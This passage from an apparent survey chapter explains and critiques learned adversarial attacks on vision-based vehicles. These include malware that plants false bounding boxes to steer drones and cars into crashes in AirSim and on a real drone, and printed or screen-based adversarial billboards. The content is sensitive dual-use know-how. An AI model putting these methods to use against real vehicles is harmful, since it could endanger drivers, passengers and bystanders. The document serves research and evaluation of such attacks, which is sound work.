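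A vehicle is harder to attack than a Pong agent for two reasons. First, the malware that Yoon and colleagues study has no access to the vehicle's state. Second, the victim model is a detector that outputs bounding boxes instead of action scores, so the attacker cannot retrain that output to predict reward the way Tretschk's team did.

Yoon and colleagues train four parts: the attack generator, the attack policy (which they call the actor), a state estimator, and a critic. The critic predicts future reward and is needed only during training. Because the generator learns only from its detection loss, all the long-term learning happens in the actor, which outputs three numbers per frame.

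### A state estimate from predicted frames

A single frame can show where a car is in the image but not how fast the drone is approaching it. Two identical frames may come from a hovering drone and from one moving at 3 metres per second, and the same false box would affect their flights differently. Some memory of earlier frames is therefore necessary. Yoon and colleagues update a vector $\mathbf{h}_t$, the state estimate, by the recurrence

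$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1}=\mathrm{GRU}\big(\mathbf{h}_t,\;E(x_t),\;a_t\big),\qquad \hat{x}_{t+1}=D(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}).$$

Here $E$ is an encoder that compresses the frame $x_t$, $a_t$ is the actor's choice, and $D$ is a decoder that turns the new estimate into a predicted next frame. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a small network that computes how much of the old value to keep and how much to overwrite for each entry of the vector. The estimate starts as random noise. The prediction must account for $a_t$ because the false box causes much of the drone's motion.

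Training minimises the difference between predicted and actual frames, averaged over stored sequences. The paper calls the encoder, GRU and decoder together a dynamic autoencoder. The autoencoder is not given the drone's velocity, but it cannot predict how much larger the car will look in the next frame unless the estimate $\mathbf{h}$ contains some equivalent of velocity, so it learns to encode that information.

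Yoon and colleagues argue that if the network predicted the next frame perfectly from $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $a_t$, then $\mathbf{h}_t$ would meet one standard definition of a system's state. This is reasonable, but for reinforcement learning $\mathbf{h}_t$ should also be enough to predict the reward, and the training does not enforce this. Prediction error is averaged over all the pixels, most of which typically show road, buildings and sky. A distant car may cover only half a percent of them, even though the whole attack depends on it.

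The paper's equation and step-by-step algorithm also differ by one frame. In the equation above, $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$ depends on frames up to $x_t$, so the decoder has to predict a frame it has not yet received. In the algorithm, $\mathbf{h}_{t+1}$ already includes $x_{t+1}$, so the decoder only has to reproduce a frame it has just received in compressed form, which is easier and requires less information about velocity. However, the algorithm gives the actor the current frame, while the equation gives it information that is a tenth of a second old.

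### The actor and the critic

The actor is a network $\mu$ that computes $a_t=\mu(\mathbf{h}_t)$, a list of three numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding converts these numbers into one of the detector's 980 anchors. One number determines the box shape, and the other two determine its position in the grid.

The attacker wants the choices that lead to the most reward over the rest of the flight, but the reward after one step shows little of that. The critic fills the gap. It is a network $Q(\mathbf{h},a)$ that estimates the discounted sum of future rewards if the attacker chooses $a$ now and follows the actor afterwards. Its training target is

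$$Q^{\text{target}} = r+\gamma\,Q\big(\mathbf{h}',\mu(\mathbf{h}')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\mathbf{h}'$ is the next state estimate. The critic minimises the squared difference between $Q(\mathbf{h},a)$ and this target.

Suppose the drone kept moving, which earned the attacker 0.1, the critic values the next situation at 2.0, and $\gamma=0.9$. Then

$$Q^{\text{target}}=0.1+0.9\times2.0=1.9 .$$

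If the critic had valued the original choice at 1.5, its squared error is 0.16, and the update raises the estimate towards 1.9. The target relies on the critic's own estimate of the next situation, which may be wrong. But every target also contains one real reward, and over many updates the information in those rewards spreads backwards from the end of a flight to the decisions that led there. (The formula as printed has no separate case for the last step, where nothing follows and the target should be the final reward alone.)

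The discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much future rewards count in the attacker's current decision. A final reward of 30 that is 40 steps away, or four seconds at ten frames a second, is worth 0.44 now if $\gamma=0.9$ and about 20 if $\gamma=0.99$. If the attacker also earned 0.1 per step for keeping the drone moving, those rewards would be worth 1.0 in total at $\gamma=0.9$ if they continued indefinitely, and would influence its decision more than where the flight ended.

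The actor learns by maximising the critic's estimate of its own choices,

$$J=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}Q\big(\mathbf{h}_m,\mu(\mathbf{h}_m)\big),$$

over $M$ stored state estimates. The derivative of $Q$ with respect to $a$ shows which way to shift the false car, and the actor's parameters move accordingly. Training the actor therefore requires no derivatives of the simulator, the controller or the detector. Even the rounding step, which has no useful derivative, causes no trouble, because the critic takes the unrounded numbers as input. The cost is that the actor can only be as good as the critic.

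This arrangement resembles the weaker baseline in the Pong experiment, where one network chose an action and a separate procedure tried to impose it. The vehicle attack has an advantage, though, because the actor's rewards come from flights in which the generator was already producing the perturbations. If the generator cannot create a convincing car in some corner of the image, choosing that corner earns little reward, and the critic learns to give it a low value.

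The actor can only choose a false car from a fixed set of places and shapes. If the best attack were to erase every detection for a second, or to make a box grow gradually, the actor could only approximate it or could not carry it out at all. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris, 2022) later expanded these options by letting the actor choose the width and height of the false box directly.

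### Why the parts learn at different speeds

All four parts train together, and each changes what the others have to learn. As the generator improves, the same action by the actor moves the drone differently, so the critic's estimates become outdated. Changes in the actor also take the drone to new places, where the state estimator has to predict unfamiliar frames.

The standard remedy is to let some parts learn much faster than others. The slow parts are then almost stationary relative to the fast ones, which can settle before their problem changes noticeably. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) analysed this for a generator and a discriminator in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They explain that a generator that changes too quickly keeps driving the discriminator into new regions before using what the discriminator learned in the old ones.

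Let $\epsilon_n$ be the size of a part's $n$th parameter update, relative to its gradient. In the 2021 vehicle attack, Yoon and colleagues require

$$\frac{\epsilon_n^{\text{generator}}}{\epsilon_n^{\text{estimator}}}\to0,\qquad \frac{\epsilon_n^{\text{estimator}}}{\epsilon_n^{\text{actor}}}\to0,\qquad \frac{\epsilon_n^{\text{actor}}}{\epsilon_n^{\text{critic}}}\to0 .$$

The critic learns fastest, followed by the actor, the state estimator and the generator. The ratio of each component's step size to that of the next faster one must also keep shrinking towards zero. If the critic's step size were always ten times the actor's, for example, their ratio would stay at 0.1 and the condition would fail.

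One schedule that meets the condition uses step sizes of $n^{-0.6}$ for the critic, $n^{-0.7}$ for the actor, $n^{-0.8}$ for the estimator and $n^{-0.9}$ for the generator. The ratio of each step size to the one before it is then $n^{-0.1}$. The shortest of the three training runs had at most about 20,000 updates (40 episodes of up to about 500 steps), and by then $n^{-0.1}$ has only fallen to 0.37. A schedule could therefore satisfy the limit and still barely separate the speeds during an actual training run.

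Yoon and colleagues used Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradients. They justify this by citing Heusel's team, who extended their convergence proof to Adam. That proof doesn't cover the vehicle attack:

- It concerns two networks, whereas the attack has four parts that affect one another.
- The gradients have to be Lipschitz, meaning that they cannot change abruptly. Heusel and colleagues note that networks with the common ReLU activation fail this condition.
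- For Adam, the theorem assumes gradients over the full data and a stable average of their squares, as well as internal averaging settings tied to the shrinking step size. The attack learns from random samples of stored flights, and the flights themselves change as the actor learns.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change on its own. An attacker could reach such a point and still have a poor attack. Heusel and colleagues also warn that a network's learning rate does not directly determine how much it disturbs the other network, so a larger rate for the supposedly slow one may be harmless.

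The order of learning speeds appears to have been a matter of judgement. In their 2022 follow-up paper, Yoon and colleagues made the state estimator learn fastest, ahead of the critic, though a year earlier they had made it the second slowest. They cite the same two lines of work for both orders and say they followed "heuristics and theories".

The actor and critic learn from stored state estimates instead of stored frames, so their data becomes outdated as the estimator changes. This happens more gradually with a slow estimator. A fast estimator, however, can settle early and then give the critic reliable input. The 2022 paper reasons that estimation is part of evaluating the policy, and that evaluation should learn faster than the policy itself. Neither paper compares the two orders, so it remains unclear how much the choice matters.

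### Three scenarios in AirSim

Yoon and colleagues tested the 2021 attack in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars built on a video game engine. In the first scenario, a drone flies towards a car at an intersection, and the attacker tries to move the drone away from the scene. The reward was the one given earlier, with small amounts for movement and a final amount equal to the distance from the starting point. Training took 150 episodes.

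The second scenario adds more cars and three people, and the attacker tries to push the drone to the right. At each step, the attacker received a reward of 0.1 if the drone was moving right at more than 0.01 metres per second and −0.1 otherwise. The final reward was proportional to how far right the drone ended up. Training took 2,000 episodes.

In the third, one car followed another, and a Kalman filter smoothed the detected box before the controller used it. The reward at each step was proportional to the gap between the cars. An episode ended when the following car collided, which added 100 to the reward, or after 500 steps, which added nothing. The team trained this attacker for only 40 episodes.

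After training, they ran ten episodes with the attack and ten without it in each scenario, and compared the final rewards:

| Scenario | Training episodes | Without attack | With attack | Mann-Whitney $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone away from the scene | 150 | 16.7 ± 0.16 | 33.3 ± 2.10 | 100 |
| Drone to the right | 2,000 | −1.36 ± 0.415 | 0.048 ± 0.951 | 87 |
| Car loses the car ahead | 40 | 1.48 ± 0.14 | 70.9 ± 44.4 | 100 |

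The figures after ± are standard deviations. The Mann-Whitney test compares every attacked run with every normal run, 100 pairs here, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the attacked run scored higher. A value around 50 would mean no difference. In the first and third scenarios, every attacked run scored higher than every normal run. If the attack had no effect, this would happen in about one in 185,000 experiments. Yoon and colleagues report $p<0.01$ for all three scenarios.

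The first result is the clearest. The drone ended up twice as far from its starting point, with little variation between runs. But the distance was measured from the start, not from the car the drone was following, so a drone that flew straight past the car would also have scored well.

The second result is statistically solid, but the attack only cancelled the drone's usual leftward drift and did not steer it to the right. Normally the drone drifted to −1.36. Under attack it finished at almost exactly zero on average, and with a standard deviation of 0.951, some attacked runs must still have ended on the left. This attack also had by far the longest training of the three. The reward may partly explain the lack of rightward steering, since it was the same for drifting right at 2 centimetres per second as for flying right at 2 metres per second.

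The mean score of 70.9 in the third scenario mostly reflects how often the following car collided, not a gap of 71 metres between the cars. The paper doesn't give the number of collisions, but the car probably collided in about seven runs out of ten, because seven runs that scored 100 and three that scored about 3 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation.

The scenario's reward also mixed two aims. Yoon and colleagues describe the goal as making the car lose track of the one ahead, and the reward at each step encouraged a wider gap, but the large reward at the end was for a collision of any kind. The attacker seems to have learned mainly to earn that final reward. A collision is arguably the more serious outcome, and the attack achieved it despite a filter meant to smooth out brief detection errors.

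Ten runs per condition are enough to show that these attackers changed how the simulated vehicles moved, but they are weaker evidence about the training method. Reinforcement learning can give different results when repeated from a new random start, and the comparison appears to involve only one trained attacker per scenario. The attackers were also compared only with no attack, so an attacker that put the false car in a random place, or always in the same corner, might have achieved part of the effect without any learning over time. The team's 2022 follow-up repeats the training and removes parts of the system to see what each contributes.

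### Camera only, after training

Once trained, the attack needs only camera frames from the vehicle. Yoon and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier attacks, which also required the vehicle's position or the identity of the tracked object. The 2022 paper goes further and formulates the learning problem itself so that the method uses only the image stream.

That describes deployment. During training, the simulator calculated the attacker's reward at every step from the drone's speed, its position, the distance between the cars or whether a collision occurred. These are the same physical quantities that the malware supposedly cannot obtain. The 2022 paper also defines its rewards from the vehicle's state. An attacker could perhaps estimate some of these quantities from the images, for example by treating a shrinking box as a growing distance, but neither paper tries this.

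The generator learned through a copy of the victim's detector, which amounts to white-box access. The attackers also needed a vehicle that they could fly or crash from the same starting conditions up to 2,000 times, with a controller that responded as the real target's would. Because the actor learns how that controller reacts to a false box, its choices could be less effective against a drone with a different maximum speed or a different response to losing its target.

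Tretschk and colleagues state similar assumptions for their Pong attack: the attacker has gradient access to the victim during training, the game is the same in training and testing, and the victim does not change afterwards. They say the attacker has to be retrained if the victim is updated. In the AirSim vehicle experiments, each attacker was also trained and tested in the same simulated scenario. These experiments show that an attacker with a faithful simulator and a copy of the detector can learn to redirect a vehicle using only its camera feed, but they don't test how well the attack would work on a different street, with a different detector, or outside the simulator.

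## Deciding when to attack, and the tests in simulation and on a drone

In the 2021 attack, the generator altered every frame, even when it had little chance of creating a convincing false car. A failed perturbation gains the attacker nothing and may reveal the attack. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a switch in their 2022 follow-up (revised in 2023). At each time step, the switch either applies the generator's perturbation or passes the original frame to the detector. They compared versions of the attack with and without the switch in four simulated environments, and also tested the attack on a real drone.

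### Two predictions of one loss

The switch uses the generator's loss $l_t$ for the current frame and the target proposed by the actor (the attack policy). The target is now the position, width and height of a false box. The loss is the one normally used to train YOLOv5, the victim's detector, but with the false box in place of the correct answer. It is low if the detector reports a box close to the target and nothing elsewhere. Unlike the 2021 loss, it has no term for how much the image changes, so only the scale $\alpha$ keeps the perturbation small.

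Two networks predict this loss. One receives only the state estimate $\mathbf{h}_t$, while the other also receives the proposed target $\mathbf{a}_t$. Both learn by minimising squared error on recent flights, which pushes their outputs towards the averages

$$\hat{l}_0(\mathbf{h}_t)\approx\mathbb{E}[l_t\mid\mathbf{h}_t],\qquad \hat{l}_1(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\approx\mathbb{E}[l_t\mid\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{a}_t].$$

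Here $\hat{l}_0$ is the loss to expect from a typical target in the current situation, and $\hat{l}_1$ is the loss to expect from this particular one. If $\hat{l}_1$ is lower, the generator can probably produce the proposed box better than usual, and the switch favours attacking.

The comparison involves some chance. Dropout, which turns off a random selection of a network's units, makes each network give slightly different predictions when it runs several times on the same input. The switch fits a normal distribution to each network's predictions, draws one value from each distribution, and attacks if the draw for the proposed target is lower. Yoon and colleagues call this conditional sampling. Suppose the predictions for a typical target average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and those for the proposed target average 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The probability of attacking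 is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2.0-1.7}{\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.6)\approx0.73,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal averages, it would be 0.5.

This rule compares a target's expected loss with the average for the same situation, so it doesn't measure how well the generator works. The switch favours attacking when the expected loss is 4.8 and the average is 5.0, but not when the expected loss is 1.1 and the average is 1.0, although the second attack is far more likely to work. Yoon and colleagues want the attacker to wait until the generator becomes proficient, but with an untrained generator whose losses are uniformly high, the switch would still attack about half the time.

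It is also unclear how much the two predictions can differ. The actor computes its target from the state estimate, so $\mathbf{a}_t=\mu(\mathbf{h}_t)$. Once the actor has stopped changing, the state estimate already determines the target, and

$$\mathbb{E}[l_t\mid\mathbf{h}_t]=\mathbb{E}[l_t\mid\mathbf{h}_t,\mu(\mathbf{h}_t)].$$

The second network then has no extra information. Differences can still come from older targets in the stored flights, any random exploration, and the two networks' own errors. But as training settles, the switch should behave more like a coin toss. In the four simulated environments, it turned the attack on in 55, 43, 73 and 50 percent of frames.

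An attacker with a copy of the detector could more simply run the altered frame through the copy and measure the loss directly. This would take one extra detection per frame. The experiments don't include a switch that works this way.

The paper also states the decision rule in two opposite ways. In the text, the attack stays off if the draw for a typical target is lower than the draw for the proposed one. In Algorithm 1, the step-by-step summary, the same condition turns the attack on. The text fits the stated aim, while Algorithm 1 would reserve the attack for targets that the generator handles worse than average. Yoon and colleagues left the contradiction in the manuscript accepted for *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, though three of its figures agree with the text. Algorithm 1 is probably a misprint, but we can't confirm from the paper alone which version ran in the experiments.

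### Why Neural Thompson Sampling failed

Before settling on conditional sampling, the team tried an existing method for multi-armed bandit problems, which are named after a row of slot machines. In these problems, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends on its pick. It has to balance picking options that have given high rewards so far against exploring options it has hardly tried.

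*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to predict each option's reward. The algorithm places a normal distribution around each prediction, draws one value per option, and picks the option with the highest draw. It then observes the actual reward and updates the network. An option with little data has a wide distribution, so the algorithm occasionally draws a high value for it and tries it.

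The switch chose between attacking and not attacking, with the generator's loss as the outcome. Yoon and colleagues explain that this loss doesn't depend on the choice. The generator computes its perturbation first, and the frame and the target determine the loss whether or not the perturbation reaches the victim. Both options therefore have the same expected loss, so a bandit algorithm can't learn which is better. Conditional sampling avoids this problem by comparing a typical target with the proposed one, because their losses can differ.

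The attacker's reward would have been a more natural outcome for a bandit to learn from, because applying the perturbation does change how the vehicle moves. However, one altered frame may take seconds to have a visible effect, and bandit algorithms usually assume that each choice promptly produces its own reward.

The failed method also seems to differ from Neural Thompson Sampling, the algorithm it was named after. Yoon and colleagues attribute the use of dropout to Zhang's team, but Zhang and colleagues calculate the width of each distribution from the network's gradients. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) lists dropout and Neural Thompson Sampling as separate approaches. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about Zhang's algorithm, although neither version would work if the outcome didn't depend on the agent's choice.

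### Four simulated environments

The team trained each learned attack five times in each environment, for 200 episodes a time, and reported the last ten episodes of every run. All four environments use YOLOv5:

- **Drone and car.** A drone flies towards a car at an intersection and normally stops about 15 metres away. The attacker's final reward is the drone's distance from that car. This is a better measure than the distance from the starting point that the team had used in 2021.
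- **Cars and trucks.** The intersection has more vehicles and two people. The final reward is the drone's sideways position.
- **Car following.** One car follows another, with a Kalman filter to smooth the detected box.
- **Traffic.** A car follows another among several vehicles, using a tracker called SORT that can follow many objects at once. The attacker tries to make it lose the car ahead.

The table gives the mean final reward with its standard deviation, and then the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. "Generator only" has neither a state estimator nor a switch, and the last column has both.

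| Environment | No attack | Per-frame optimisation | Generator only | With state estimator | With switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and car | 15.7 ± 0.0; 0% | 15.7 ± 0.1; 0% | 30.1 ± 8.3; 74% | 29.7 ± 8.1; 76% | 27.8 ± 9.2; 52% |
| Cars and trucks | 1.8 ± 1.8; 0% | −0.4 ± 2.3; 0% | 5.4 ± 13.3; 18% | 9.4 ± 6.3; 36% | 2.6 ± 10.6; 20% |
| Car following | 0 ± 0; 0% | 3.0 ± 4.6; 30% | 7.0 ± 4.4; 66% | 7.4 ± 4.4; 74% | 7.6 ± 4.3; 76% |
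| Traffic | 3.7 ± 4.2; 6% | 3.2 ± 3.5; 4% | 10.4 ± 3.7; 30% | 9.9 ± 2.2; 2% | 9.3 ± 4.8; 10% |

The collision rate means something different in each row. In the drone-and-car environment, collisions were a by-product. An episode ended once the drone was more than 40 metres from the car, so no final reward could be much above 40. The generator-only attack averaged 30.1, so in the 74 percent of episodes that ended in collisions, the drone's average final distance from the car must have been at least about 27 metres. In most of these episodes, therefore, the drone had flown away from the car and hit something else.

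In the car-following environment, the collision rate and the final reward measure practically the same thing. The main text describes the reward as the distance to the car ahead, but according to the appendix, a collision earns 10 points plus the car's speed. The results fit the appendix, since the mean reward is almost exactly ten times the collision rate in nearly every column.

The collision rate is a poor measure of success in traffic, because the main text describes a reward for making the car fall more than 50 metres behind the one ahead. With the state estimator, the attack caused collisions in only 2 percent of episodes but still earned a reward of 9.9, presumably because the car nearly always fell that far behind. The appendix adds a reward of at least 20 for a collision, but the results don't fit that formula. If the 30 percent of generator-only episodes with collisions had each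 earned at least 20, a mean of 10.4 would require a standard deviation of at least 6.3, but the table reports 3.7.

In the 2021 experiments, an attack meant to push the drone to the right only cancelled its leftward drift. For a further test in the cars-and-trucks environment, the team trained attackers with the reward for sideways movement reversed, and the drone ended up on the opposite side. This is better evidence that the attacker can choose a direction.

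### What the state estimator and the switch contributed

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the state estimator improved final rewards overall. Adding it to the generator raised the mean in two environments, from 5.4 to 9.4 with cars and trucks and from 7.0 to 7.4 in car following. It lowered the mean slightly in the other two, from 30.1 to 29.7 and from 10.4 to 9.9. Apart from the cars-and-trucks result, the differences are much smaller than the spread between episodes. The reward averaged over time rose in one environment, stayed the same in one and fell in two.

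The estimator was meant to supply the vehicle's velocity, but the attacker may not have needed the velocity for these tasks. If a false box at the edge of the image pulls the drone away from the car at any speed, an attacker with no memory can succeed by putting the box there every time.

The switch reduced the number of altered frames and the average change to the images. The next table gives the image difference, an $L_2$ measure in units of $10^{-4}$. The last column divides the average difference by the attack rate to estimate the average change per altered frame.

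| Environment | Attack rate with switch | Generator only | With state estimator | With switch | With switch, per altered frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and car | 55.3% | 3.94 | 7.61 | 4.11 | 7.4 |
| Cars and trucks | 42.7% | 2.68 | 2.74 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Car following | 72.8% | 3.16 | 2.61 | 2.06 | 2.8 |
| Traffic | 49.6% | 9.1 | 10.6 | 5.56 | 11.2 |

In three environments, the attack changed each altered frame about as much with the switch as without it. The switch reduced the total change by leaving some frames unaltered, and skipping half the frames at random would have reduced it about as much. The study didn't compare the switch with random skipping, so it can't establish that the timing helped.

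With the drone and car, the generator-only attack earned a higher reward than the switched attack and changed the images slightly less on average, although it altered every frame. The perturbations there seem to have been larger when the attack included the state estimator, and the switch then applied them half as often.

Adding the switch to the attack hardly changed the mean reward in car following and lowered it slightly in traffic and in the drone-and-car environment. With cars and trucks, the mean reward fell from 9.4 to 2.6, close to the 1.8 that the drone scored under no attack. The team also reports that conditional sampling earned higher rewards than Neural Thompson Sampling. This is true in three environments, but with cars and trucks Neural Thompson Sampling earned more, at 6.0.

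If the switch worked as intended, it would attack more often when the generator's loss was low, so the attack rate and the loss would be negatively correlated. The correlations for conditional sampling were −0.06 with the drone and car, −0.11 with cars and trucks, 0.26 in car following and 0.24 in traffic. The switch behaved as intended only very weakly in the first two environments, and did the opposite in the other two. The main text shows only the cars-and-trucks result, where the correlation was most favourable and the attack lost most of its effect.

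For Neural Thompson Sampling, the correlation was 0.19 with the drone and car, 0.73 in each of the next two environments, and 0.06 in traffic. A loss that doesn't depend on the choice explains why this method failed to prefer low losses, but not why the correlation reached 0.73. The attack rate and the loss may both have drifted during training, when the team collected these data.

### Fifty episodes from five training runs

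The published results list the sample size as 50, which is ten episodes from each of five training runs. Those ten episodes come from nearly the same networks, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two episodes of one run, 50 episodes carry about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{50}{1+9\rho}$$

independent ones. For $\rho=0.5$, that is about nine. Yoon and colleagues don't report $\rho$ or the results of each run, and the attackers were still learning during the episodes that count.

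After this correction, most differences between versions of the attack are too small to rule out chance. In car following, the collision rates of 66, 74 and 76 percent correspond to 33, 37 and 38 episodes out of 50. Chance could easily produce such differences even if all the episodes were independent. The fall from 76 to 52 percent in the drone-and-car environment would be unlikely to occur by chance with 50 independent episodes, but it could with only nine.

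The comparison with no attack is much more reliable in the same two environments. Normal operation caused no collisions there, while every learned attack without a switch caused at least 33. Each run had only ten episodes, so at least four of the five runs must have included collisions. With cars and trucks, the generator-only attack caused nine collisions, which could all have come from a single run. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over 8 or 20 separate runs, but their bandit experiments are much easier to repeat.

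### A baseline with several handicaps

Yoon and colleagues also compared their attacks with per-frame optimisation, this time running inside the control loop. The optimiser took 20 steps per image and produced a new perturbation about once a second. Counting that delay is fair, but the team chose the number of steps, and fewer steps would have produced cruder perturbations that matched the current frame better. They varied the number of steps and the scale $\alpha$ in the car-following environment, but the main results include only one setting per environment.

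The baseline also couldn't learn where to put the false box. The researchers placed this target by hand to suit the aim, for instance on the left if the vehicle was supposed to move left. A hand-placed target may be well chosen, but it is fixed and can't respond to the vehicle's motion. The baseline therefore differs from the learned attacks in both how it makes perturbations and how it chooses targets. Running the generator with the same hand-placed target would have separated their effects. As in 2021, the team didn't try random targets either.

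The baseline was also allowed much larger perturbations in the first three environments, where the limit $\alpha$ was 0.8 for the baseline and 0.05 for the learned attacks, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the baseline had no effect on the drone approaching the car and caused fewer than half as many collisions as the learned attacks in car following. These results favour the learned attacks, at least when the baseline's optimiser is this slow and its target is chosen by hand.

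In traffic, every method had the same limit, $\alpha = 0.05$. The baseline's image difference rounds to zero, while those of the learned attacks ranged from 3.7 to 10.6. The baseline's optimiser barely altered the images, so the car drove much as it did without an attack.

Yoon and colleagues add that the baseline was as effective as their own methods for values of $\alpha$ above 0.2. They presumably mean in the traffic experiment, which they had just described, because the baseline was clearly weaker in car following at 0.8. If so, the traffic results show the baseline only at a setting where it did nothing and omit the settings where it matched the learned attack. The learned attack is still stealthier, since it needs about a quarter of the brightness change, but an attacker who didn't care about visible changes could apparently have misled this car without training a generator.

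### One crash indoors

The physical test used a DJI Tello, a miniature drone, to track a bottle in an office. The drone sent camera frames and its altitude over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which ran the object detector, the controller and the attack, and returned velocity commands. The "malware" was another program on the researchers' own computer, so the test didn't require breaking into the drone. The Tello also has motion sensors, a barometer and a downward-looking system for estimating velocity. These help it follow commands, but they can't show that the detector has located the bottle in the wrong place.

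The attacker trained while the drone flew, and its goal was to make the drone crash. Yoon and colleagues report that the drone "crashed successfully" after ten minutes of training, and they published a video of the crash.

The flight shows that the system can run on real images and with real communication delays, while its parts update 5 to 15 times a second. It doesn't show how reliable the attack is. At the usual 5 percent significance level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success probability above 0.05, and even this bound assumes that the team would have reported a failure.

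The flight is even weaker evidence that the attacker learned anything. The attacker trained for ten minutes at ten frames a second, or 6,000 frames, and spent some of them trying out bad choices. In a small room, a randomly placed false box or an ordinary tracking error might also crash a drone. The team reports no control flights with the attack turned off or with randomly placed boxes, and no repeat flights with the trained attacker held fixed. A few dozen such flights would be cheap with a drone this small, and would help show whether the training contributed to the crash.

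## Learned patterns on objects in the scene

An attacker without access to the image stream can put a pattern on an object in the scene, but the same pattern has to work from the moment the camera can resolve it until the vehicle has passed. In a test scene from *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), a roadside billboard grows from 51 by 51 pixels to 155 by 156 in a 640 by 480 frame, or from under 1 percent of the image to nearly 8 percent. Its outline also changes with the viewing angle, and its colours with the light.

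### One pattern for many views

Let $p$ be the pattern and $v$ the view, meaning the distance and angle from which the camera records the object. Write $x\oplus_v p$ for the frame $x$ after $p$ has replaced the object's surface, warped to fit its outline in that view. The attacker solves

$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(T(x\oplus_v p)\big)\Big]+\lambda R(p),$$

where $\ell$ is the attack loss on the resulting frame, lower being better for the attacker. Each training step picks a recorded frame, warps the current pattern into it, applies a random transformation $T$ such as blur or a change in brightness, and computes the loss. The gradient then runs back through the transformation and the warp to the pattern. The last term usually penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur away. Researchers call the average over $T$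 "expectation over transformation", a method that Xie and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues.

A pattern trained this way is universal, in that a single $p$ serves many frames. The expectation covers only the views and transformations that the attacker included in training, so the pattern may fail under others.

A fixed pattern is equivalent to an attack generator that ignores its input and always returns the same $p$. If all the attacks can alter only the same surface, and the generator is flexible enough to return a constant, then

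$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_{p}\ell(x,p)\big]\;\le\;\min_{\phi}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,G_\phi(x))\big]\;\le\;\min_{p}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(x,p)\big].$$

As an invented example, suppose the pattern has one adjustable brightness $p$ between 0 and 1, and causes a steering error of $10p$ degrees from far away and $20(1-p)$ degrees from nearby. An attacker who could change the brightness as the car approached would choose 1 and then 0, for an average error of 15 degrees. The best fixed brightness is 0, which gives an average error of 10 degrees but has no effect until the car is close.

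### Training against a passing car

Three studies from 2018 to 2020 handled the changing view in different ways. All three used white-box attacks, computing gradients through the victim model, against networks that steer directly from camera images.

Zhou and colleagues optimised one billboard image over all the frames of a recorded approach. In the notation above, they solve

$$\max_{p}\;\sum_i L\big(f(x_i\oplus_{v_i}p),\,f(x_i)\big),$$

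where $f(x_i)$ is the steering angle that the network computes without the pattern. The papers call this angle the "ground truth", and in the version published in 2020, Zhou and colleagues explain that it is typically the network's own prediction. The results therefore measure how far the pattern moves the network's output, which may already have been wrong.

The best value for a pixel may differ between frames. To reduce these conflicts, the algorithm proposes changes only to the $k$ pixels that most affect each frame's steering angle. It keeps a change if the total steering error rises, and occasionally keeps a worse one to avoid getting stuck. A larger $k$ usually produced larger errors. But when the team trained only on the first 40 frames of a scene, where the billboard was small, a large $k$ made the result worse, which they attribute to interference between frames.

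In 2020, Kong, Guo and colleagues, in *PhysGAN*, replaced the direct search with a generator trained on 20-frame slices of video. The victim model's own convolutional layers turn a slice into a list of features, and the generator turns those features into a sign. A discriminator pushes the sign to look like the original advertisement, and the attack term is

$$\beta\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\,l\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big),$$

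where $X$ and $X'$ are the slice before and after the new sign replaces the old one, and $l$ measures the difference in steering. The derivative with respect to $l$ is $-\exp(-l/\beta)$. A slice whose error has reached $3\beta$ thus has about 5 percent of the influence on training that an unaffected slice has, and training concentrates on the slices where the sign doesn't work yet.

Unlike the generator in malware, PhysGAN's generator runs before the attack. Someone prints its output, and the vehicle then passes a fixed pattern. PhysGAN is therefore another way of searching for $p$, in which the discriminator also constrains the pattern's appearance.

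A year earlier, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, had dropped the requirement that the pattern stay fixed. Their simulated billboard is a screen with a camera that estimates the approaching car's position and heading. For each position, the attacker first works out the steering angle $s^*$ that would put the car on a chosen path, and then optimises an image to produce it:

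$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\big|f\big(T(x\oplus_v p)\big)-s^{*}\big|+R(p).$$

The transformations include small shifts, blur and separate brightness changes for the billboard and its background. Patel and colleagues found robustness to these transformations critical to the attack's success.

They also collected their training views differently. Starting from the car's initial position, they optimised an image, let the simulated car respond, added its new position to the training set, and repeated the process. The training set thus came to include views that occur only because the attack has already moved the car. Zhou's team tried to cover such views by recording a human driving abnormally past the billboard. (Later attacks train patterns through a model of the car's dynamics, or find misleading road markings by search.)

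### Results on recorded drives

Zhou's and Kong's teams used the same three public collections of driving images: 101,396 from Udacity, 45,568 recorded to test a DAVE-2 network, and 14,999 from the KITTI dataset. Each team took seven short scenes from these collections, each with a roadside sign, and replaced the sign digitally. Both attacked small networks that steered using a single forward-facing camera.

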